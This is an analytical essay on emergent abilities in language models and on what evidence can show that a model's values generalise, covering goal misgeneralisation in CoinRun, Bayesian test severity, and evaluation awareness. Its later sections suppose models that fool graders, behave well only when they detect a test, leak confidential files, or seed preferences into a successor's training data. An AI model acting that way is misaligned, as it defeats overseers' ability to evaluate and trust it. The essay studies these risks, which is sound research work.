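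Hempel and Oppenheim thought that the older doctrine, which held that some things could never be predicted, encouraged "an attitude of resignation" that stifles research. Their own version of it allows that someone may find the missing theory.

### Gaps that helped biologists

Explanations in biology often have gaps, and some have been useful. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, use the term "mechanism sketch" for a description of a process in which some steps are missing. Researchers can see from a sketch what they still have to find out, and they may later complete it or have to abandon it.

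Their main example is how cells make proteins. A protein is a chain built from twenty kinds of amino acid, and their order determines which protein it is. In 1953, the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram that showed where the energy for the process came from and where in the cell it took place, but no step in it put the amino acids in order. To explain the order, James Watson proposed in 1954 that RNA, a molecule related to DNA, had holes of different shapes, and that each amino acid fell into a hole that fitted it.

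Other biologists were able to discover that Watson was wrong. Most of the RNA then known was in the ribosomes, where proteins form. If holes in this RNA set the order of the amino acids, the RNA should have varied between species as much as their DNA does, but it was very similar across species. The answer involved two other kinds of RNA. Messenger RNA carries a copy of the order from the DNA, and transfer RNA brings each amino acid to the matching place on the copy.

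Suppose Zamecnik had written under his diagram that the order emerges from the chemistry of the cell. He would have been right, and no experiment would have contradicted him, including the one that ruled out Watson's holes. But the claim would not have helped anyone find messenger RNA.

In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver (2006) calls words such as "activate", "encode" and "process" filler terms when they stand for an activity without describing it. They are harmless as long as people remember that they are provisional, but Craver thinks people who forget this have "only an illusion of understanding".

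Neuroscientists handled one filler term unusually well. A nerve impulse occurs when the cell's membrane briefly lets sodium and potassium ions through. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for this, in which the membrane's openness to sodium is a fraction *m*³*h* of its maximum. The numbers *m* and *h* lie between 0 and 1 and change with voltage and time. One can picture sodium getting through only when three particles are in place, each with probability *m*, and a fourth, blocking particle is absent, with probability *h*. If *m* is 0.9 and *h* is 0.5, the membrane's openness to sodium is 0.9³ × 0.5, or about 36%, of its maximum.

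The equations reproduced the shape and speed of the impulse and much else, and Hodgkin and Huxley won a Nobel Prize for the work. But they insisted that this success was not evidence for the particles, because very different equations would probably have fitted as well. Others began to talk of "channels" in the membrane. At meetings of the Biophysical Society from 1965 to 1973, prominent scientists would ask anybody who used the word to declare first that it implied nothing about the mechanism. Biochemists later isolated the channels, which are proteins, and worked out how they open and close.

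Craver would call the story about the particles a how-possibly explanation, a conjecture about parts that could produce the behaviour. A how-actually explanation describes the parts that do produce it. For example, you can multiply two numbers by sliding a pair of sticks marked with logarithmic scales, but most people don't multiply that way. The distinction matters for language models because several different arrangements inside a network could produce the same polite answer.

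To use a placeholder honestly, a speaker has to say what is missing and how somebody could find it. For example, someone might say of a language model, "Something in pre-training makes this model keep secrets that nobody trained it to keep. We don't know whether it is novels, professional codes of conduct or something else, but we could find out by leaving each of them out in turn." If the speaker had said only that discretion is an emergent property of large models, listeners might have thought there was nothing more to look for.

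### Four versions of one prediction

The same standard can improve a sentence that people who are hopeful about AI might well say:

> Good values will emerge from human text.

This rules out almost nothing. It doesn't tell us which models it applies to, what they will do or how often. If a model trained on human text behaves badly, the speaker can reply that it wasn't large enough, that the text was poor or that the values have yet to emerge. The speaker can begin by describing the behaviour:

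> An assistant trained mainly on human text will refuse at least 95 of 100 bribes in situations unlike any in its post-training and with no sign that anyone is watching.

This version rules out an assistant that takes six of the bribes. Let us assume that its developers want it to turn them all down, so that the count has something to do with alignment. The sentence no longer contains the word "emerge", and has lost nothing by it. But it doesn't explain why the assistant turns down the bribes. In this respect it is like Hodgkin and Huxley's equations, though they had far better evidence for theirs. To offer an explanation, the speaker has to add a cause:

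> It will do so because the text contains many accounts of trusted people turning down bribes, and few that approve of taking them.

Now an experiment could refute the claim even if the assistant behaves perfectly. Suppose that researchers remove those accounts, train the model again from the beginning and leave everything else the same. If the new assistant still turns down 95 bribes, the accounts weren't the reason, and the speaker was right about the behaviour but wrong about its cause. Post-training might have taught the model to refuse anything suspicious, for instance. The third version is still only a how-possibly explanation, because it leaves out what happens between the text and the refusal. The speaker could fill in that step too:

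> The network, in learning to predict these accounts, forms an internal quantity that is high when an act betrays somebody's trust. Post-training makes the assistant avoid acts for which this quantity is high.

This claim predicts that if researchers find the quantity and reduce it, the assistant will start to take bribes. An assistant that refuses bribes but sells its users' secrets would count against the claim, since selling secrets betrays trust as taking bribes does. The claim also predicts that the quantity will stay low, and the assistant will fail to hold back, in cases that human writers have seldom recognised as betrayal. One such case might be a model slipping its own preferences into its successor's training data. If researchers found the quantity and these predictions held, the speaker would be close to a how-actually explanation.

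If each version includes the previous ones, each is no more probable than the one before. People defending the claim may therefore be tempted to retreat to the first sentence when criticised. That sentence is the easiest of the four to believe only because it rules out so little.

The claim that deception will emerge from reinforcement learning needs as much explanation as the claim that aligned behaviour will emerge from training. Someone who believes it should be able to say how often and in which situations a model will deceive people, which rewards cause the deception and through what internal mechanism, and what change to those rewards would leave the model honest.

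## What did the dispute over emergent capabilities establish?

Researchers have argued since 2022 about emergence in language models, mostly over abilities such as arithmetic. Many of the sudden jumps in performance that began the argument depended on how people scored the models. Others still appear under fairer scoring, and researchers have predicted a few of those by studying what the models were learning.

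### Abilities that seemed to come from nowhere

A language model's pre-training loss falls smoothly as developers use more computation, and this trend holds over a more than ten-million-fold range. Scores on particular tasks can change less smoothly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. They called these abilities emergent and concluded that nobody could predict them simply by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

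In the standard example, three-digit addition, accuracy rises from 1% to 8% to 80% across three model sizes, figures that Berti and colleagues trace to a 2022 study by Deep Ganguli and others. Wei and colleagues put the turning point at 13 billion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 68 billion for Google's LaMDA. They warned that the size at which an ability appears isn't fixed, since better data might let smaller models acquire it.

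A lack of improvement as models grow can be misleading, as happened with Word in Context, a benchmark that tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that the cause might be its architecture or its training objective. They proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google later scaled PaLM, a model of the same general type as GPT-3, from 62 billion parameters to 540 billion, and the largest version beat chance without the suggested change.

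Wei and colleagues also considered whether the scoring caused the jumps. If a long answer counts only when every part is right, gradual progress on the parts may not show up for a long time. On six of the tasks, they found that small models were already giving the right answer a higher probability while their scores stayed near chance. But they thought scoring was "at best an incomplete explanation", because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

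### How steady improvement can look like a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo expressed the suspicion about scoring as a formula and tested it. Suppose an answer consists of ten tokens, the words or fragments a model produces one at a time. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*^10.

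| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

In the middle column, an ability seems to be absent and then appear. The right-hand column shows the same three models making steadily fewer mistakes.

To connect this with model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss on each token is (*N*/*c*)^*α*, where *N* is the number of parameters, *c* is a constant and *α* is a negative number. The chance of getting one token right is then exp(−(*N*/*c*)^*α*), and the accuracy on an answer of *L* tokens is roughly

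accuracy ≈ exp(−*L* × (*N*/*c*)^*α*)

The formula predicts the addition figures surprisingly well. It implies that the negative logarithm of accuracy should fall as a fixed power of model size, whatever the length of the answer. That quantity is 4.6 at 6 billion parameters and 2.5 at 13 billion, which gives a power of about −0.78. Extending the same rule to 175 billion parameters predicts an accuracy of 72%, not far from the actual 80%. If accuracy is instead plotted against the logarithm of model size, a straight line through the first two points predicts only 32%. The calculation was made in hindsight from just two points, and rounding in the original percentages could move the 72% anywhere between 60% and 83%. Even so, the standard example of an unpredictable jump looks fairly predictable with the right formula.

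Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems by counting the wrong tokens, and the jumps became smooth slopes. They also gave the models many more problems, because a model that is right once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a test of a hundred questions. With enough questions, even the smallest models scored above chance.

In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the abilities that people had listed as emergent appeared under just two ways of scoring. One gives credit only if the output matches the right answer exactly. The other gives full credit if the model assigns the right option the highest probability, and none otherwise.

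"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" shows that the choice of measure can produce an apparent jump in ability. It describes networks of different sizes trained to compress and reconstruct small photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but counting only the photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff made the ability to reconstruct images seem to appear suddenly in the larger networks.

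Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities in larger models. But the paper calls only some previously claimed abilities mirages, and says that nothing in it should be taken to mean that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

### What the scoring explanation leaves out

Several researchers replied in Quanta Magazine in 2024. Jason Wei argued that in arithmetic the right answer is all that matters. Tianshi Li of Northeastern University pointed out that Schaeffer and colleagues hadn't explained how to predict which scores would jump, or when, so in that sense the abilities were still unpredictable.

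Wei's argument is sound when applied to whether a model is already useful. Someone sending money needs every digit of the account number to be right, so strict scoring is the proper measure for that task. But partial credit is better for forecasting when the model will become useful, because it shows progress that strict scoring misses.

Partial credit can also measure the wrong thing. Berti and colleagues give the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 gets only one digit wrong but is out by 7,000. They also object to how Schaeffer and colleagues searched BIG-Bench for jumps. The search divided the range of a series of scores by the typical step between neighbouring models, and counted a result above 100 as emergent. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% have a range of 85 and a typical step of 10, which gives 8.5. This series wouldn't count as emergent, although most people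 would call it a jump. The objection is fair, but it doesn't affect the 92% figure, which comes from a list that Jason Wei compiled by hand.

Stronger evidence comes from jumps that remain when the scoring method changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, measured the probability that models gave to the correct option in two sets of exam questions, one in English and one in Chinese. This measure has no cutoff, yet performance stayed level for a long time and then began to improve. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same moment.

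*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that partly supports both sides. Researchers usually train one model of each size, because training is expensive. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their seeds, which fixed the starting weights and the order of the data. The task was to add numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, models that had learned the task and models that had not, with few in between. The proportion that had learned it rose gradually with model size.

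They found the same pattern in a real language model, Qwen2.5, with half a billion parameters. They erased its last layers and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies scored close to zero because they hadn't learned to answer in the right format, while others scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The two clusters remained when they used a continuous measure. A version with three times as many parameters reached chance level or better every time.

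If this is right, the jump is real for each model, because a model either has learned the task or hasn't, but the probability of learning it changes smoothly with model size. A graph with one model at each size can then show a sudden jump or a gradual rise, depending partly on luck.

A study by Sun and Wang, which Berti and colleagues describe, found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks across thousands of publicly available models. This is weaker evidence against sudden jumps in ability than it seems, because model families can jump at different sizes. If GPT-3 learns to add at 13 billion parameters and LaMDA at 68 billion, an average over many families will rise gradually even if every family jumps.

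Researchers still disagree in 2026 about whether emergent abilities appear suddenly (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, recommends checking whether a jump still appears when the scoring, the mix of easy and hard questions, or the prompt is changed, and whether anyone can find a mechanism for it. Few of the abilities on the original lists have been through all four checks.

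### Examples in the prompt

The check on prompts comes partly from Sheng Lu and colleagues, who argued that many emergent abilities were really one ability, in-context learning. A model learns in context when it uses examples in its prompt to work out what to do, without any change to its weights. Most of the tests behind the original claims put a few solved examples before each question. Larger models might therefore have scored better because they had become better at learning from examples, without having separately acquired abilities such as arithmetic and logic.

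According to Berti and colleagues, Lu's group tested models from four families on 22 tasks. Without examples in the prompt, the models did only slightly better than guessing, and the jumps disappeared on all but two tasks. One of the exceptions tested knowledge of Hindu mythology, which mostly takes memory, and the other tested the grammar of nonsense words. The group concluded that in-context learning explained the apparent jumps in reasoning, and that training models to follow instructions had not given them real reasoning ability.

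Berti and colleagues doubt that this conclusion still applies, since later models, including ones that developers trained with RL to reason at length, do very well on hard mathematical and scientific questions. That is a good reason not to apply Lu's result to current models, but it doesn't invalidate the result for older models or the method behind it. Lu's group proposed a cause, removed it and checked whether the ability disappeared. Their account doesn't explain why larger models learn better from examples.

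### Predicting a jump before it happens

Some researchers have tried to predict jumps instead of arguing about whether they are real. Du and colleagues trained more than thirty models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of text, and compared them by pre-training loss rather than size. Models with the same loss scored about the same on twelve sets of questions, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on.

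On eight of the sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and mathematical word problems, every model stayed at chance level until its loss fell to about 2.2. At that loss, a model is on average about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among nine equally likely ones. Scores then rose gradually rather than suddenly. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found a similar pattern in toy models, which mostly acquired an ability at the same loss regardless of size, though the smallest was an exception.

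Loss predicts a model's abilities better than size does, but it has limits. Du and colleagues trained all their own models on the same data, and Berti and colleagues cite a case in which two models with the same loss had very different abilities. We also can't infer the loss at which a fifth ability will appear from the fact that four appear at 2.2. Du and colleagues accept this, and still define an emergent ability as one that nobody can predict by extrapolating from models with higher loss.

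Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to locate the bend using only models that haven't reached it. They describe performance as

performance = *A* × max(*E* − loss, 0) + *B*

where *B* is the score from guessing, *E* is the loss at which improvement begins and *A* is how fast scores rise after that. Fine-tuning a weak model on a task makes the improvement begin at a higher loss, so the ability appears in models that would otherwise be too weak. The more examples the researchers use, the further *E* moves. They measured *E* for several amounts of fine-tuning, fitted a curve, and followed it down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt.

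This method located the bend to within 0.1 units of loss on four benchmarks. In some cases it worked with models that had used only a quarter of the computation needed to reach the bend. Those models' ordinary scores were no better than guessing. Snell and colleagues could forecast the bend because they intervened on the models and measured their responses.

A simpler system shows why a jump might occur. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a network in which the strength of each skill is the product of two weights, and each weight grows at a rate that depends on the size of the other. If both start close to zero, they barely change for a long time, and then each speeds up the other's growth until the network has learned the skill. Other things being equal, a skill that is half as common in the training data takes twice as long to appear. After fitting this model to the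 first skill that a small neural network learned, the researchers could predict when the later ones would appear.

### Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell look inside the network

All of this concerns scores, which Krakauer and colleagues (preprint 2025, published 2026) think can't show whether anything has emerged. They compare a jump in ability to the jump in a computer program's performance when the programmer writes the last loop it needs to do anything useful. Nobody would say that a new level of organisation had appeared in the program.

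As they use the word, emergence requires coarse-grained variables that "screen off" the details beneath them. If *M* is the value of such a variable, *W* is the full set of weights and activity in the network, and *B* is the behaviour, then

P(*B* | *M*, *W*) ≈ P(*B* | *M*)

Once we know *M*, knowing the details hardly improves our prediction. Economists use unemployment and interest rates this way, as an imperfect substitute for following every person in the economy.

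They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold before anyone uses the term:

- **Scaling:** adding more components produces a new organisation that has a simpler description.
- **Criticality:** the system changes rapidly at some point, as water does when it freezes, and needs a new description afterwards.
- **Compression:** the system forms a compressed internal representation and makes use of it.
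- **Novel bases:** the system finds a small "alphabet" of elements from which it can build up the regularities in its data.
- **Generalisation:** what the system acquired for one task helps it with different ones.

They also distinguish two ways order can arise. In "knowledge-out" emergence, many simple, similar parts follow simple rules and produce something complex, as molecules do when they form a crystal. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system takes its structure from a complex environment, as brains, economies and language models do. The more human writing already contains, the less remarkable a capability is in a network trained on it, and the more evidence we need that the network has formed a compact model.

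Their main test case is OthelloGPT, a network trained on the board game Othello. Players place discs on a 64-square board, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs. The representation of the board that researchers found inside the network would be a good example of compression, because many different games can lead to the same position, and only the current position determines which moves are legal.

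Krakauer and colleagues have two reservations about OthelloGPT. The analysis that found a "bag of heuristics" suggests that the network may rely on many narrow rules about particular moves and squares, which would be much less compact than a representation of the board. They also think there was only weak evidence that the network used its representation of the board to choose moves, since a network can contain information without using it. The researchers didn't compare larger networks with smaller ones, so the result doesn't show an effect of size. OthelloGPT is therefore a candidate for emergence in Krakauer and colleagues' sense but not in Wei's.

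This standard is demanding, and according to Berti and colleagues nobody has applied it to most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list, but it can be applied. In *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026), Zichao Wei trained a tiny network of 18,658 parameters to judge whether arithmetical expressions were well formed. The network developed an orderly internal pattern that partly matched the chart a standard parsing algorithm would produce, with a correlation of 0.71. Zichao Wei then trained the same network on two languages too simple to need such analysis. The network learned them, but the pattern hardly appeared. If it had appeared there too, it would probably have been a by-product of the network's design.

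### A theory that predicts where the jump will fall

In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) set three conditions for calling a capability emergent. Performance on a task must improve abruptly, performance on other tasks must improve at the same time, and the model must at that point learn some structure in the data that those tasks depend on. They then built a system in which they could check all three.

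One study trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on an invented language with 900 nouns and 18,000 properties, divided equally into ten classes. A noun can take properties only from its own class, so a man can walk but a telephone can't. The training tasks were writing sentences, unscrambling shuffled ones and building sentences around given words. The models learned the grammar within about 100 steps of training. At about 1,000 steps they abruptly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together, and soon afterwards they improved at the other tasks.

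The models took longer to learn which descriptions suit which nouns. Eventually they were right 30% to 35% of the time. Memorising the pairs in their training data would have got them to 20% at most, so they must have been working out pairs they had never seen.

Lubana and colleagues explain this with percolation theory, which deals with how connections spread through a network. In this network, each noun and each property is a dot, and a line joins each pair that the model has seen together. If the model has seen that a man walks, that a lawyer walks and that a man is stoic, a path leads from "lawyer" through "walk" and "man" to "stoic", so the model has grounds for inferring that a lawyer can be stoic. When there are few lines, the dots form many small clusters, and few such inferences are possible. As lines are added at random, the clusters at some point quickly join into one large one.

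For *E* nouns and *K* properties, this happens at about √(*E* × *K*) lines. With 100 nouns and 400 properties, it takes about 200 of the 40,000 possible lines. With 1,600 properties, it takes about 400. The theory therefore predicts that quadrupling the number of properties doubles the training a model needs to reach the jump.

The researchers had already noticed that the jump came later when there were more properties. The theory correctly predicted the size of this delay for descriptions but not for unscrambling, where the delay grew as *K*, the number of properties, to the power of 1.5. Four times as many properties therefore meant eight times as much training. When the researchers doubled the number of nouns, the power rose to nearly 2. They have no explanation for this, but suspect that unscrambling also depends on other things the model is learning.

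This is a toy language, and nobody has shown that large models acquire their abilities by percolation. Still, the percolation account is a kind of emergence claim that the original definition couldn't provide. It specifies the structure the model acquires and how the jump should move when the data changes. The researchers tested that prediction and found that it fails for one of the tasks.

### Claims that values will emerge with scale

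Anyone who predicts that aligned behaviour will emerge in Wei's sense needs grounds other than the trend in smaller models, because if that trend is a good guide, the behaviour isn't emergent. The definition doesn't supply those grounds either. When Wei and colleagues wrote, no model could yet beat chance on dozens of BIG-Bench tasks. They called these tasks prime candidates for future emergence, but their definition gave them no way to predict which would be next.

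Other evidence could support the prediction. Snell and colleagues predicted jumps when ordinary scores showed no sign of them, and Lubana and colleagues predicted how one such jump would move. A forecast about values could use similar methods, such as measuring how much fine-tuning it takes to make models of different sizes reliably honest in unfamiliar situations.

People who expect deception to appear suddenly in larger models also need more evidence than a trend in smaller ones. The absence of deception in today's models would be compatible with their prediction, but can't be evidence for it. They do have one advantage, since a danger nobody can forecast is a good reason to test each new model carefully, but this doesn't justify any particular estimate of how likely deception is.

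A graph showing that larger models behave better would also leave the cause unknown. The models may have acquired a general concern for the people they deal with, or they may only have become better at following the instructions in their prompts, most of which ask for good behaviour. Lu's method suggests removing the instructions to see whether the good behaviour remains. To meet the standard of Krakauer and colleagues, someone would also need to find a variable inside the network that predicts its conduct without the network's finer details. Features that correspond to a persona are one candidate. Until someone finds such a variable, "emergent" is a filler term in Craver's sense.

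The choice of measure matters at least as much for conduct as for arithmetic. Suppose that a company gives a model 1,000 confidential files, and that the model has the same small, independent chance of leaking each one. If it keeps each file secret with probability 0.99, it will almost certainly leak something. At 0.999 it has a 37% chance of leaking nothing, and at 0.9999 a 90% chance. A researcher who records only whether anything leaked will report that discretion suddenly emerged, while one who counts leaks will report steady progress. The company may reasonably care more about whether anything leaked, because one leak could ruin it, but the count of leaks is more useful for predicting how the next model will do.

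The figures would be different if the leaks weren't independent. A model that leaks files whenever it disapproves of their contents might keep 999 ordinary files secret and then leak the most important one. The company would learn very little about this risk from an average over ordinary files.

Zhao and colleagues give another reason for caution. If the same training method can produce two clusters of models that differ in whether they can add long numbers, it might also produce two that differ in how they behave in unfamiliar situations. Nobody has shown that this happens with values in large models. But a company that finds that one large model it trained behaves well has learned less than it might think about the next one it trains in the same way.

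Even a perfect science of capabilities would not fully explain aligned behaviour. A model that correctly adds thousands of new pairs of long numbers must have some way of adding them, and it hardly matters why it does so. Motives matter more for good conduct because several different ones can produce it. Wei and colleagues' list includes TruthfulQA, a test of whether models answer questions truthfully. The largest version of Gopher, a Google DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, scored more than 20 percentage points above chance on it, while smaller versions did no better than guessing. That score is good evidence that the largest model could pick out true answers, but much weaker evidence about whether it would give a true answer when a false one served it better, and adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't change that.

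## What evidence should support a claim about how values generalise?

Good conduct in training is weak evidence of good values because quite different motives could have produced it. A claim about how values generalise needs evidence from situations where those motives would lead to different behaviour.

Suppose a company trains a model to handle customers' money, and the model behaves impeccably throughout. It may hold the values its developers intended, but it may instead seek whatever its graders reward, or behave well only when it thinks someone is testing it. These rival hypotheses all predict the same observed behaviour, so we can't tell from that behaviour which values the model has, a problem philosophers call underdetermination.

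| What the model has learned | Ordinary graded tasks | An obvious test with a grader it can fool | Real use, with nobody checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intended values | Behaves well | Behaves well | Behaves well |
| To seek whatever graders reward | Behaves well | Fools the grader | Hard to predict |
| To behave well when tested | Behaves well | Behaves well | May behave badly |

The company can't find out which row describes its model by giving it more ordinary graded tasks.

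### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known demonstration of this problem used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used RL to train an agent to play it. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. The levels varied widely, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

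The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent's skills carry over to a new situation but it pursues the wrong goal there. The scoring was correct, but in the training levels going right earned exactly as many points as going to the coin and was apparently easier to learn.

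The agent might also have learned to run to the wall, so the researchers let it pass through the wall at the end of the level. An agent that was seeking the wall should have stopped there or come back, but the agent kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. Another part of the same system, the "critic", had learned something different. The critic estimates how well the game is going, and it rated positions at the wall highest. Its ratings were about the same with or without a coin in view.

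Later work replicated and complicated the result. Langosco and colleagues had already found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering coins over only the last fifth of each level was enough to make the agent look for them anywhere. The remedy was less effective in a maze game, where Langosco's group trained a mouse to find cheese in the top right corner. The mouse kept using the corner as a guide until they varied the cheese's position over quite a large area.

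*CoinRun* (2023) shows how easy it is to misread a score. A standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, but this is weak evidence that it had learned to pursue coins, because a baseline agent got the coin in 55.50%. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let the agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. When they used the agent's internal state to decide when it should ask, it asked only after it had gone wrong. Further investigation suggested that the internal state didn't represent the coin at all. If so, it is misleading to say that the agent preferred running right to collecting coins, because it may never have detected the coins.

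Unlike the CoinRun agent, language models are trained on a great deal of writing about human values and can describe them well. But a language model could know what its developers want and still pursue something else. CoinRun shows that an agent can behave perfectly in training while having the wrong goal, but it doesn't show how often this happens in language models.

It is encouraging that so few levels made such a difference. But the researchers knew which goals they had to separate and could do so by moving the coin. Developers of a language model first have to think of the relevant rival goals. Some situations that would separate those goals, such as a real opportunity to take over a company, are ones nobody wants to create.

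### How much a passed test should change our minds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much we learn from a test:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(result | intended values) / P(result | rival)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. All the numbers in the following examples are invented.

Suppose a model is equally likely to have the intended values or a rival set. A model with the intended values would pass a certain test with probability 0.99, and one with the rival values would pass it with probability 0.95. A pass multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, which raises the probability that the model has the intended values from 50% to 51%. On a different test the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, so a pass triples the odds and raises the probability from 50% to 75%. The second test is much more informative, even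 though a model with the intended values fails it more often.

Repeating a weak test sometimes helps. Suppose a model with the intended values has a 1% chance of failing each test, and the rival has a 5% chance, with each result independent of the others. Then 100 passes would multiply the odds in favour of the intended values by about 62. But if the 5% is instead the chance that the rival doesn't recognise this kind of test, the 99 passes after the first add nothing in favour of the intended values, because a rival that recognises one test recognises them all. A flawless record can even count against the intended values, since a model that has them would pass all 100 tests only 37% of the time, whereas a rival that never fails when observed would always do so.

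In CoinRun, the likelihood ratio between "seeks the coin" and "goes right" was about 1 on every training level, so thousands of successful levels didn't help to distinguish them. Langosco and colleagues write the inference about an agent's goal in the same way:

P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal)

They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex environments, and that the starting probabilities, P(goal), are hard to choose. Nobody can calculate these numbers for a large language model. The formula is still useful because it makes us ask how likely the rival was to pass.

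The philosopher Deborah Mayo makes a similar demand without assigning probabilities to hypotheses. In her account, a claim has passed a severe test if the result agrees with the claim and the test would very probably have given a worse result if the claim were false. If a model would pass a test 95% of the time even under the rival hypothesis, the test isn't severe, however well the model does on it. A test can be severe against one rival and useless against another. For example, an audit that is good at catching models that fool their graders may never catch a model that behaves well whenever it detects an audit.

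### Seven standards for a claim about values

A claim about how a model's values generalise should name a behaviour and a way of measuring it, as the prediction about refusing 95 of 100 bribes did. The behaviour should be specific, because an overall score can hide changes in particular behaviours. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, looked for changes in behaviour after fine-tuning. In a preliminary run covering seven aspects of alignment, the overall score didn't change, but self-interest and acceptance of human oversight clearly shifted.

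The claim should also state the range of conditions it covers. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason step by step before it answers, on medical advice, and varied how much of the advice was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned first, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful, and changed only when the share reached 90%. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Somebody who had tested the model only with reasoning on would have concluded that it resisted the training, but businesses often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money.

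Nobody can test every condition, so the claim needs a reason to expect the behaviour in the untested ones. It therefore needs an intermediate cause, something inside the model that training produced and that produces the behaviour. In Kaplan's experiment, readings of the model's internal activity moved steadily with the harmful share even while the answers stayed the same, so checking those readings would have given a warning that was missing from the answers.

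At least one prediction should be made in advance and not be shared by rival explanations. The permeable wall made such a prediction possible, since an agent seeking the wall would not have run on through it. Predictions made after the results are known are less convincing because people can choose whichever result suits them. Kaplan chose to study self-interest and oversight after seeing them shift in the preliminary run, and so wrote new questions for the main experiment. Developers don't always commit themselves in advance. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety report for its newest models, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the company that the models didn't cross its next threshold for biological risk, but complains that it hadn't made clear what result would have done so.

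To show what caused a behaviour, researchers need to change the suspected cause and compare the result with a control that is alike in every other way. Kaplan compared fine-tuning on harmful medical advice with fine-tuning on correct medical advice, because any fine-tuning might change a model somewhat. He also compared two samples from the same unchanged model, to see how much difference chance alone would produce. In a study he cites of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the same version gave a different answer when asked again in 2.8% of cases for one measurement and 7.0% for another.

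Good values should persist under further training, or the claim should at least say how much they can withstand. Companies update their models without changing the names, and customers fine-tune them for special purposes. Kaplan describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

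Finally, the evidence should come from models about as capable as those the claim is about. A more capable model has more ways to misbehave and may be better at recognising tests. Effects can also vary with model size. Kaplan cites work in which harmful medical advice caused much weaker misalignment in a model with 8 billion parameters than in one with 32 billion. His own models had 9 billion and 8 billion parameters, so his results are more useful for deciding how to measure such changes than for predicting how large they will be in the most capable systems.

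No single study has to meet all seven standards, since several studies can support one claim.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It makes the rival in the last row of the table unusually hard to exclude. Suppose that this rival recognises a test with probability *r*, and always behaves well when it does. When it doesn't recognise the test, it still behaves well with probability *b*. Then

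P(pass | rival) = *r* + (1 − *r*) × *b*

Suppose *b* is 0.3 and a model with the intended values passes 99% of the time. If the rival recognises only 20% of tests, it passes 44% of the time, and each pass multiplies the odds in favour of the intended values by 2.25. If it recognises 90%, it passes 93% of the time and the factor falls to 1.06. A test can therefore come to provide almost no evidence as models get better at recognising it, even though scores stay the same or improve.

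Current models are good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models transcripts of both kinds and asked which were which. If you pick one test transcript and one real one at random, the weakest models rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%. Guessing would give 50%. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. Because the researchers asked the models to make this judgement, the results don't show how often models think about tests unprompted.

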